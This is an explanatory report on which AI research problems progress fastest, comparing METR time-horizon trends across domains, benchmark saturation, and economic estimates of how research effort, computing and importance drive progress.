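# What predicts which AI research problems will progress fastest

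## How progress on a research problem is measured, and how much it varies

Artificial intelligence (AI) research progresses at very different speeds, even on similar problems. Chess, Go and poker are all competitive games with fixed rules, but programs surpassed the best humans at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016, and at poker between 2017 and 2019. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, cites these games in its July 2025 study *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* as a reminder that a small change in a task can make a large difference to AI performance.

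Predicting which problems will progress fastest would help people who fund research, plan products or write regulation. Possible predictors include how many researchers work on a problem, how valuable a solution would be, whether the necessary data and hardware already exist, how easy the problem is, how easily solutions can be checked, and whether general-purpose models get better at it without being built for it. Testing these predictors against past progress requires a measure of progress, and different measures can rank the same problems differently.

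### Research problems and benchmarks

A research problem is a capability or property that researchers are trying to give AI systems, such as speech recognition or transfer learning (using what a system learned on one task to do better on another). A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. It measures one aspect of the problem, so a system can do very well on the benchmark while the problem remains unsolved. By 2018, language models scored above humans on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks, as the essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, from the newsletter Second Thoughts, points out.

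The gap between models' general scores and their performance on real work has not closed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, recently gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the institute's standard for an employee. The six included the two models in the title, which hold the top places on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the institute's general score of model ability.

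People also tend to confuse the level that systems have reached, the rate of progress, and the date of solution. The rate of progress is how fast a stated measure improves per year. The date of solution is when the level crosses a threshold that people accept as solving the problem, so it depends on the starting level and the threshold as well as the rate. Suppose that AI systems can handle one-minute tasks on problem A, and that this length doubles every four months. On problem B they can already handle four-hour tasks, but the length doubles only every 20 months. Progress is faster on A, but if handling an eight-hour task counts as the solution, B is solved first, in 20 months against 36 for A. If the threshold is 40 hours, A is solved first, in 45 months against 66 for B.

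### Four measures of progress

The most familiar measure is the benchmark score, the share of test items that a system gets right. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. For example, if a system's odds of success (successes per failure) multiply by 2.7 every year, a score of about 5% rises to 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% in the following years. The odds grow at a constant rate, but the yearly gain in score rises from 7 points to 23 and then falls back to 7. A straight-line forecast will therefore be too low if it is based on the first two years and too high if it is based on the middle years.

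For systems that already do well, counting how many times the error rate halves is often a better measure of progress than counting percentage points of accuracy. A speech recogniser that goes from 20% of words wrong to 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, has halved its error rate three times, although its accuracy has risen by only 10, 5 and 2.5 points. This measure suits applications in which every error matters. It works badly when accuracy is low, because a rise from 2% to 10% correct multiplies successes by five but cuts errors only from 98% to 90%. It also fails when accuracy is near 100% if part of the answer key is wrong, because correct answers to those questions are marked as errors, which keeps the measured error rate from falling further.

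Neither measure allows a comparison between an easy test and a hard one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon for that purpose. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the system takes. METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

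To get a horizon, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the AI system six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the probability of success is 50%. METR's software tasks give an average β of roughly 0.6, so each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. A system with a one-hour horizon would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be only about 12 minutes.

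The doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double. In January 2026 METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later, at 320. That is a factor of 5.3, or 2.4 doublings, so the doubling time between those two models was a little under four months. (METR corrected a statistical mistake in its estimates that March, so the exact values have since moved.)

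An agent can consistently succeed or fail on individual tasks whose length matches its 50% horizon. When METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours always succeeded on around a third of them, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Task length is based on how long humans take, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January suite that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the others. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to the small and, in his view, biased sample of people who supplied the times. He also objects that the tasks can be scored by a program and involve no other agents, few limits on resources and little penalty for mistakes. METR itself lists these differences between the tasks and ordinary work. They are good reasons to doubt that a horizon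 shows how well an agent would do a job, but they matter less when comparing growth rates, provided that the tasks stay unrealistic in the same way from year to year.

Another approach is to fix the result and track how much compute it takes to reach. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model fastest on standardised hardware, and only the training method may change. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the required time has dropped from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, across 82 documented improvements. This is a 33-fold speed-up, or about five halvings. The measure has no ceiling at 100%, and it picks up progress that the scores of the largest models can hide. However, it cannot register a result that no amount of compute could previously produce.

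### The candidate predictors, and how to score a forecast

Attention, also called popularity or hotness, is the research effort and interest a problem receives, measurable in people, papers, money or talk. Importance is how much a solution would be worth, scientifically or commercially. A problem can be important and get little attention, or the reverse.

Timeliness is whether the data, hardware and earlier ideas that a solution needs are already in place. Difficulty is how much effort the problem takes once those are in place. A problem can sit untouched for decades because the hardware is missing and then turn out to be easy. Difficulty is rarely visible in advance, but the NanoGPT speedrun is a rare case where it can be estimated directly afterwards. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record, and both methods gave roughly 16 hours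 of human work for each one per cent of speed-up.

To test whether people can use these factors to predict progress, researchers need to grade forecasts. They usually use the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that a benchmark will be solved within the year scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it is solved and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

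### How far apart the problems are

METR's July 2025 study is the most direct attempt to put different AI problems on one scale of progress. Kwa and his colleagues ran almost no new experiments. They picked nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and for which they could estimate how long the tasks take humans, then fitted the logistic curve above to each. For multiple-choice tests, they added a term for lucky guesses, so that a system choosing at random among four answers gets no credit for scoring 25%.

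They fitted the curve in one of two ways, depending on the data. Where scores existed for single tasks, or for easy, medium and hard subsets, they estimated both the horizon and the slope by maximum likelihood, which finds the pair of values that makes the observed scores most probable. Where a benchmark published only one overall percentage, they could not estimate both, so they fixed the slope at 0.6 and searched for the horizon at which the predicted average score matched the real one. They checked this shortcut on METR's own software tasks, where the result of the full method was known. The results differed by less than a factor of two, and usually by less than 25%. For the trend, they kept only models whose horizon exceeded that of every earlier model.

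Self-driving needed a separate method, so the study used crowd-sourced records of how far Tesla cars travel on the company's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software before the driver has to take over. It converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, then multiplied the mean time between takeovers by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, to get the 50% horizon. If the failure rate is constant and the mean time between failures is k minutes, the probability of running t minutes without a failure is e^(−t/k), which falls to one half at t = 0.69k. A car that averages 100 minutes between takeovers therefore has a 50% horizon of 69 minutes.

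| Domain and benchmarks | Doubling time | Where the human times came from |
|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (MATH, Mock AIME) | 2 to 6 months; about 3 on Mock AIME | One researcher timing himself on MATH; estimated exam timings for AIME |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 2 to 6 months | Two expert time estimates per question |
| Software (METR's own tasks, LiveCodeBench) | 2 to 6 months; about 4 on METR's tasks | Mostly timed professionals for METR's tasks; a rule of thumb for LiveCodeBench |
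| Computer use (OSWorld, WebArena) | Similar to the rows above | Lengths of recorded human demonstrations |
| Self-driving (Tesla FSD) | About 20 months | Distance converted at assumed speeds |

A horizon that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 20 months grows by about 50%. No domain in the study had stalled or showed growth clearly slower than exponential, so the domains differ in their rate of exponential growth.

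The levels differed even more than the rates. In mathematics, science questions and software, the leading models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more. On computer use, where a system has to operate websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. But they were growing at a similar pace, which put computer use about two years behind the other group. On METR's numbers, then, the low level in 2025 was not a sign of slow progress. It may have had a narrow cause, since OSWorld traced more than 75% of the failures it sampled to inaccurate mouse clicks.

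METR left video understanding out of its main comparison because a horizon in minutes of video would have meant little. Longer videos barely made the questions harder. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

The right-hand column is the least reliable part of the table. For MATH, Kwa estimated human times by working through 28 problems himself. For LiveCodeBench, he assumed 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, partly from memory of his own interview practice. METR says the estimated trend is fairly sensitive to such choices and that readers should treat any single benchmark's result as noisy. The Tesla figure also may not represent self-driving in general. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead, but Waymo does not publish the data the method needs. The sample also favours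 fast-moving problems, perhaps because people tend to build benchmarks where progress is near. The ordering within the 2-to-6-month group therefore deserves little trust. The gap between that group and Tesla's 20 months is wide enough to remain even if the human times are considerably wrong, though it is based on one company's cars.

METR has since extended the software series, most recently in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information, the update's main result is that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about one working week, with the task length doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This report is third-hand, but the doubling time is close to METR's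 earlier estimates for the years since 2024.

The same update shows that performance varies widely within a single field. METR added tasks from AI research that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on them. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Models also fell short of humans at grading philosophical arguments. These results measure performance at one moment, so they don't show whether judgement is improving slowly or, like computer use in 2025, quickly from a low base.

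### How long a benchmark lasts

Forecasters often roughly estimate how fast a problem is progressing by how long a benchmark takes to "saturate", which happens when systems score so well that their scores no longer distinguish them. Somebody then writes a harder benchmark, and its scores are not comparable with the old ones.

Under the logistic formula, a test's lifetime depends on how quickly the time horizon doubles, how well models score at launch, and the slope. If all the tasks take humans equally long and the slope is 0.6, moving the score from 5% to 95% requires nearly ten doublings. That takes a little over three years at four months per doubling, and about 16 years at 20 months. A test on which models already score 50% at launch lasts only half as long, and a steeper slope shortens its lifetime further. A short lifetime can therefore mean that the problem is progressing quickly,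 or merely that the test was slightly too hard for the models available at launch.

METR's own task suite aged quickly even though its makers designed it to cover a wide range of difficulty.

| Version | Introduced | Tasks (of 8 hours or more) | Signs of strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Horizon 1.0 | March 2025 | 170 (14) | For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the upper bound was 4.4 times the estimate |
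| Time Horizon 1.1 | January 2026 | 228 (31) | In May 2026 METR declared values above 16 hours unreliable |
| Updated suite | November 2026 | Adds far longer and more open-ended tasks | Too new to judge |

The first version of METR's task suite was used for ten months, and the second for little more than three before METR put a warning on it. A suite can set an upper limit on a model's ability only if it contains tasks that the model fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, METR's best estimate of its time horizon was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

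Each replacement also changed what was measured. For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, revised 53 and switched to different testing software. On the old tasks alone, the switch lowered the estimate for OpenAI's o3 from 94 minutes to 78 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. METR found that o3's task scores were higher under the old software by a statistically significant margin, and takes this as evidence that o3 was somewhat sensitive to its scaffold, the program that prompts a model and gives it tools. Companies also change which tests they report. Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists nine tests from OpenAI's launch graphs for GPT-6.2 in November 2026. None of them was in METR's comparison 16 months earlier, and several are already on version 2 or higher.

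### When the ranking depends on the measure

The measured rate of progress on a single problem depends on the period and the task set. METR's software horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, using version 1.1 results where available. The older task set gives 165 days for the period since 2023. A difference of a few weeks between two problems' doubling times is therefore smaller than the change that choosing another reasonable start date can make for a single problem.

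The same data can also rank two problems differently, depending on whether progress is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. OpenAI measures how often its coding agents complete research tasks for its own staff, and the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the figures the company published in November. Success rose from 23% in March to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The shorter tasks gained slightly more in percentage points (23 against 22), but success on the longer tasks grew by a larger factor (about 2.7 against 2).

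Whether shorter or longer tasks improved faster depends on the measure. Success rose by 23 percentage points on the shorter tasks and 22 on the longer ones, while the failure rate fell by 30% and 25%, respectively. By these measures, the shorter tasks improved slightly more. But the success rate doubled on the shorter tasks and multiplied by 2.7 on the longer ones. The odds of success, which the logistic curve uses, rose 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones. All of these calculations are valid, but odds are better suited to comparing problems at different levels because gains measured in odds do not shrink artificially near 0% or 100%. Someone who has to clean up after failed runs may reasonably care more about the failure rate. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given the agents a different mix of tasks as the models improved, which could affect all of these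 measures.

The OpenAI figures also show that the measured horizon depends heavily on whose tasks are used. Fitting METR's curve to the two latest success rates, with three and six hours as typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. METR's updated suite reportedly gives a horizon of about a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% reliability. He estimates the horizon on real work at about 16 minutes in OpenAI's data, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes in Google's. The horizons that forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

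Part of that gap comes from how human time is measured. METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam notes that an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times faster. A constant difference of this kind would change the level of the measured horizons but not their growth rate. Naam argues that the growth rates also differ, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. Four months is a short period, however, and changes in the mix of tasks could have made growth look faster or slower than it was.

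## Attention: how research effort turns into progress

In the growth economics formula that relates research effort to progress, the long-run rate of progress depends on how fast the effort is growing. A larger effort speeds up a field in its early years and takes it further, but doesn't change its long-run rate of progress.

### A production function for ideas

The economist Charles Jones introduced the formula in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues applied it to single technologies and found that in industries from farming to semiconductors, research effort had to keep growing just to hold the rate of improvement steady. The estimates for software and AI use their approach.

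Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write the formula as

(dA/dt) / A = θ · I^λ · A^(−β)

A is performance or efficiency, and the left side is its growth rate. I is research input, such as the number of researchers or experiments, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps at any given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how much harder further improvement becomes as A rises.

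A benchmark percentage cannot serve as A because it stops at 100. Researchers usually use efficiency instead, which is how much less computation it now takes to reach the same result, as in the NanoGPT speedrun.

To find the long-run rate, take logarithms of both sides and differentiate with respect to time. With g_A and g_I as the growth rates of A and I, this gives

(dg_A/dt) / g_A = λ · g_I − β · g_A

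In a steady state the growth rate of A no longer changes, so the left side is zero and

g_A = (λ/β) · g_I = r · g_I

The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research effort, the percentage by which A rises in the long run for each 1% rise in research input. Fields tend towards a steady state in which A grows at the rate r · g_I. If A is growing faster than this, the work gets harder more quickly than the extra effort can make up for, and growth slows. If A is growing more slowly, growth picks up.

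The estimate of r for computer chess is 0.825. With that value, performance eventually grows about 4% a year in a field whose inputs grow 5% a year, and about 25% a year in a field whose inputs grow 30% (all rates continuously compounded). After ten years at those rates, performance is 1.5 times its starting value in the first field and 12 times in the second. The calculation does not use the number of researchers in either field.

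### A large field against a growing one

If research input stays constant, g_I is zero, and so is the long-run growth rate. Progress continues but keeps slowing down. With a constant I, the solution of the formula is

A(t)^β = A(0)^β + β · θ · I^λ · t

The growth rate of A then approaches 1/(β · t), which does not depend on I, so two fields of very different sizes eventually progress at the same rate.

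The table below shows how long this takes, using the exponents that Erdil and his co-authors estimated for chess (λ = 0.392, β = 0.476). Both fields start at the same level of performance and keep their research input constant, but one has ten times as much input. The smaller field's starting speed of 20% a year is an assumption.

| Years since start | Growth rate, small field | Growth rate, field ten times as large | Lead of the large field |
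|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 49% | None |
| 10 | 10% | 15% | 3.1-fold |
| 30 | 5.2% | 6.1% | 4.7-fold |
| 50 | 3.5% | 3.9% | 5.3-fold |

The large field progresses about 2.5 times as fast at first, but most of that speed advantage is gone after 30 years. It keeps a head start that approaches 10^r, or about 6.7-fold.

Now suppose the small field's inputs grow 30% a year while the large field's stay constant. The large field still progresses faster for about the first five years. After that the small field progresses faster, and its performance overtakes the large field's in year 14. A forecast of next year's gains should therefore consider the present amount of effort as well as its growth. Over 15 years or more, growth matters much more than present size.

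Few fields can keep growing that quickly, because they draw on the same pool of people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts growth in the number of human researchers at 4% a year. A field that started with 1% of them and grew 30% a year would employ all of them in under 18 years. A boom in attention is therefore temporary, and anyone who forecasts that it will continue needs to explain where the additional researchers will come from.

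### Estimates of r in five software fields

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of A by the growth rate of I. This works only when a field is near its steady state. Otherwise the estimate can be far off, as it is for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Erdil and colleagues measured research input as the number of tests per day on Fishtest, where developers try out changes to the engine. For output, they converted the engine's chess rating into efficiency, at about 99 points per doubling.

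The number of Stockfish tests grew 23% a year and the engine's efficiency grew 55%, so dividing the second rate by the first gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the whole formula to about 255 measurements, allowing for random jumps, gives an r of 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15. If the lower estimate is right, 23% annual growth in testing could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year, and Stockfish has been improving nearly three times as fast. Part of the gain came from a single jump in 2020, when the engine began using a small neural network to evaluate positions.

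The chess study also includes a rare direct test of whether effort helps to predict progress. The researchers fitted two versions of the model to the first 80% of the data, one using the test counts and one ignoring them, and compared them on the remaining 20%. The version with test counts assigned the later data a probability about 16 times as high as the other version did. This supports attention as a predictor, although the margin is modest for a whole data series. The researchers chose the 80% cut-off so that the 2020 jump fell in the earlier part, because otherwise the comparison would have depended on which version handled the jump better.

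For the other four fields they had far less to go on:

- computer vision
- reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from trial and error; here A is how little experience the system needs
- SAT solvers, which work out whether a logical formula can be true
- linear programming, which finds the best solution under linear constraints

For each, they had one overall figure for the improvement in efficiency and a count of the authors publishing on the subject. One observation cannot determine two exponents, so they started from a very wide prior, with 90% of the probability on values of r between 0.03 and 37.5, and updated it on that observation.

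For these four fields, the growth in input shown in the table is each field's rate of improvement divided by the simple ratio that Erdil and his co-authors report for it.

| Field and period | Time for efficiency to double | Growth in research input per year | Estimate of r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 64% | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 46% | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
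| Chess (Stockfish), 2013–2024 | About 1.5 years | 23% | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8% | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 7% | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The chess interval is a 95% interval based on the standard error, and the others are 90% intervals.

These intervals are too wide to rank the fields by r. Those for vision, reinforcement learning and linear programming overlap almost completely. SAT solvers have the highest estimate, but their interval starts below the central estimates for vision and reinforcement learning. The SAT figure is also weakly supported. Erdil and colleagues derived it by combining the two-year doubling time of Moore's law with a remark in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. The only two intervals that do not overlap are those for SAT solvers and chess,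 and research input is counted in authors for SAT solvers but in tests for chess.

Growth in research input predicts the speed of improvement much better than r does. Ranking the five fields by input growth gives exactly the same order as ranking them by speed of improvement. Ranking them by r would put SAT solvers first, yet they were the second slowest to improve. One reason is that input growth differed about nine-fold between the fields, while the central estimates of r differed only about four-fold. However, five fields measured over different periods cannot establish a rule, and causation may run partly the other way, since researchers move into fields that look promising.

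### What should count as effort

Deciding whose work to count is harder than the statistics. For chess engines, research input could mean the people working on the leading engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a new field the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from a lower base, and that makes r look smaller. Bloom and his colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light among their cases, but gave up because they did not know how to build a research series that covered generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Many AI problems raise the same difficulty because work done elsewhere contributes to the result.

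Even a long data series may not show whether research effort drives progress. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed Bloom's figures for US productivity and research input from 1948 to 2014 and estimated r at about 0.25, close to Bloom's 0.32. But the two series are so highly correlated (0.974) that, for telling λ and β apart, 67 years of data provide about as much information as three independent observations. At the usual standard of significance, the data could not rule out that research input had no effect (p = 0.13), so the claim that more researchers raised US productivity needs other evidence. The same test did find an effect for chess (p = 0.004).

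### Inputs at the leading AI companies

Research input at the leading AI companies has been growing faster than in any of the five software fields. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at these companies grew two- to three-fold a year and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. It uses three-fold as a rough figure for total research input. For output, it uses an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, so r is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

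This figure is only as reliable as the estimate of efficiency gains behind it, and such estimates vary widely. The paper lists others that range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to ten-fold for the whole development process. With inputs tripling every year, these would put r at about 0.4 and 2.1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, looks instead at the computing needed to run a model and estimates r at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). He compares this with earlier estimates, including 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). Here too, the intervals overlap too much to show which field turns effort into progress more effectively.

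The existing estimates may also overstate how much researchers contributed. As *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out, they come from years in which computing power grew rapidly alongside software. Some software improvements help only at large scale, so a gain that looks like the work of researchers may have depended on bigger computers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined this for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. At the computing scale typical of 2023, they attribute 72% of the efficiency gain (measured in logarithms) to the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers. For small models, they estimate that the total gain could be as little as 20-fold, against an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold over ten years.

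If most progress comes from a few large steps, r is an average over long periods of small refinements and a handful of breakthroughs. Growth in attention may then be useful for predicting progress over a decade but of very little use for a particular year.

### Researchers or computing power

AI researchers seem to think the number of researchers matters less to progress than computing power. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked how much slower AI would have progressed over the past decade with half as much of one of five inputs: researcher effort, the fall in computing costs, work on training data, funding, or progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI the most and halving researcher effort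 or algorithmic progress the least, though they considered all five inputs substantial.

The comparison is uneven because, in terms of the formula, the question cut the growth rate of computing but only the level of researcher effort. It supposed that computing costs fell half as much on a logarithmic scale. If costs halve every two years, they fall 32-fold in a decade, and half of that on a logarithmic scale is a 5.7-fold fall. By the end of the decade, the same money would have bought only 18% as much computing as it otherwise would, while halving researcher effort would have left 50% of the effort. A steady loss of growth should slow progress more, even if the two inputs are equally useful.

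Respondents may also have misread the question. Grace and colleagues found suspiciously many answers of 0% and 100%. The five inputs are not separate causes, because algorithmic progress comes largely from researcher effort.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, approach the same issue with economic data. The output of AI papers and patents doubles about every ten years, while the computing available doubles about every two. To explain the gap, they use a standard production function,

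Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where Y is research output, K is computing capacity, L is the number of people in relevant occupations and A is productivity. They did not choose α to fit the AI data. They took it from the share of income that does not go to staff in US research organisations, which is about 0.2. Five doublings of computing then produce one doubling of output, which matches the five-to-one gap.

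With this α, 1% more people raises output by 0.8%, while 1% more computing raises it by 0.2%. Computing still contributes most of the growth because it grows much faster. This fits the survey result without implying that researchers matter little. It also means that a problem with a fixed number of researchers can keep progressing as long as their computers keep improving, which a head count alone would not show.

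The model explains benchmark results less well. Measures based on benchmarks doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than papers. Douglas and Verstyuk think this is partly because AI's share of all computing has risen, whereas their model holds it constant. They note that Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

### Communities around benchmarks

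The number of teams working on a benchmark is a more specific measure of attention than the size of a whole field, but using it to compare benchmarks is difficult. Douglas and Verstyuk combine results from 8,858 task-dataset pairs into one index of progress, giving more weight to benchmarks with more contributions. Because of this weighting, the index follows popular benchmarks closely but cannot show whether they improve faster than others.

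A fair comparison would also have to correct for the number of attempts. A benchmark's record is the best score submitted, so it tends to rise with the number of submissions even if nobody has a new idea. Suppose scores vary randomly around the same average with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 10 submissions will be about 1.5 points above the average, and the best of 100 about 2.5 points. A benchmark with 100 submissions can therefore have a record one point higher than a benchmark with 10 through luck alone. The effect matters most near the top of the scale, where one point may be a large part of the year's progress.

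### AI agents as research labour

So far, research effort has meant mostly people and computers. AI agents now do some of the work, so effort can grow without new staff. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Counts of staff and authors don't measure this growth.

They ask whether progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing. In their model, with r equal to 1, this happens only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by at least 15%. To see how close the companies are to that threshold, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI made little difference to engineers' productivity at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and used a later survey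 in which Anthropic's staff reported a four-fold gain, which works out at 9% per point. They think the four-fold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably lower, but they expect it to rise as models improve.

Tadepalli's result is less definite. He distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work a given amount of computing can do on them. Acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough, which happens in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading that figure as a probability, since the inputs are uncertain and come from past rather than current AI development.

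His treatment of the tasks that AI cannot do is more useful for comparing research problems than the 49% figure. Research tasks depend on one another, so the ones that still need people limit overall progress. With his central value for how well tasks can substitute for each other, a field in which agents can do half of the tasks could raise its effective research effort at most six-fold, even with unlimited computing power. At 90% of the tasks, the limit is more than 300-fold. If the share stays at half, the field speeds up for a while and then returns to the growth rate that its human researchers can support, so growth stays faster only if the share keeps rising.

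A forecaster would therefore want to know how much of the work agents can do in each field, and how quickly that share is changing. Little public data exists on this. Anthropic has divided its own model research into 378 task categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but Tadepalli notes that it has published only the totals.

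## Importance: whether valuable problems move faster

Researchers put more effort into valuable problems, and they hurry when they expect rivals. In structural biology, where economists have measured this closely, valuable projects took roughly 10 to 20% less time than other projects, but their results were worse. This effect is small compared with the differences in speed between AI problems.

### From value to speed

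The prospect of money or recognition for solving a valuable problem attracts researchers and funding. The extra effort speeds up progress, at least for some years. The researchers also compete to be first, so each finishes sooner than they would have alone.

Any of these steps can fail. The people who would benefit from a solution may be unable to pay for it, or whoever finds it may get little credit. The money may attract people who have no promising approach, or who all try the same approach. Competition may also lead researchers to check their work less so they can publish sooner, which produces a first answer quickly without speeding up a good one.

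The mathematician Richard Hamming, who spent 30 years at Bell Labs, thought that a problem, however valuable, was important only if someone had a reasonable "attack" on it, meaning an approach with a fair chance of working. In *You and Your Research* (2008), the transcript of a 1986 talk, he recalls asking chemists at lunch what the important problems in their field were, and later why they weren't working on them. But in a passage that *The Hamming Question* quotes, he says that he and his colleagues ignored time travel, teleportation and antigravity, although success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize and any sum of money. He did not count these problems as important because nobody had a reasonable attack on them.

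This is sensible advice for choosing a project, but it counts a problem as "important" only if it is tractable. Suppose that half of 100 problems are valuable, that half are tractable, and that the two properties are unrelated. Researchers solve 60% of the tractable problems within ten years and 10% of the others, whatever their value. They therefore solve 35% of the valuable problems and 35% of the rest. But if "important" means both valuable and tractable, they solve 60% of the important problems and only 27% of the others. Importance seems to predict progress even though value has no effect. Forecasters who ask experts how important a problem is should therefore ask separately what a solution would be worth and whether anyone knows how to start.

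Hamming also saw a danger in aiming only at great problems. He thought famous scientists often became unproductive because they stopped doing the small work that grows into large results.

### Racing to solve proteins

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested whether importance speeds up research in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Scientists deposit nearly all their solved structures in one database, the Protein Data Bank, which records when they reached each stage of a project and scores the quality of the result.

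Their theory has two scientists who may be working on the same protein. A scientist who has started the project chooses how long to spend on it, m, to maximise

e^(−ρm) · P · Q(m) · [π · a + (1 − π) · b]

P is the project's potential, and Q(m) is the quality of the work, which rises with the time spent, m. The discount rate ρ makes later rewards worth less, π is the chance of finishing first, and a and b are the shares of credit for coming first and second. Because P multiplies the whole expression, raising it does not by itself change the best choice of m. In this model, importance speeds up a project only by attracting rivals, who make waiting riskier. Coming second forfeits only part of the credit. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams who lose a race get 21% fewer citations.

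They measured each structure's potential by predicting how highly it would rank by citations in its first three years. They used only facts that scientists could have known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it. They used a statistical method called LASSO to select the useful ones from more than 4,000 such characteristics. The predictions are a rough guide, explaining about 18% of the variation in citation rank, and they reflect a protein's importance to other scientists rather than to patients or drug companies.

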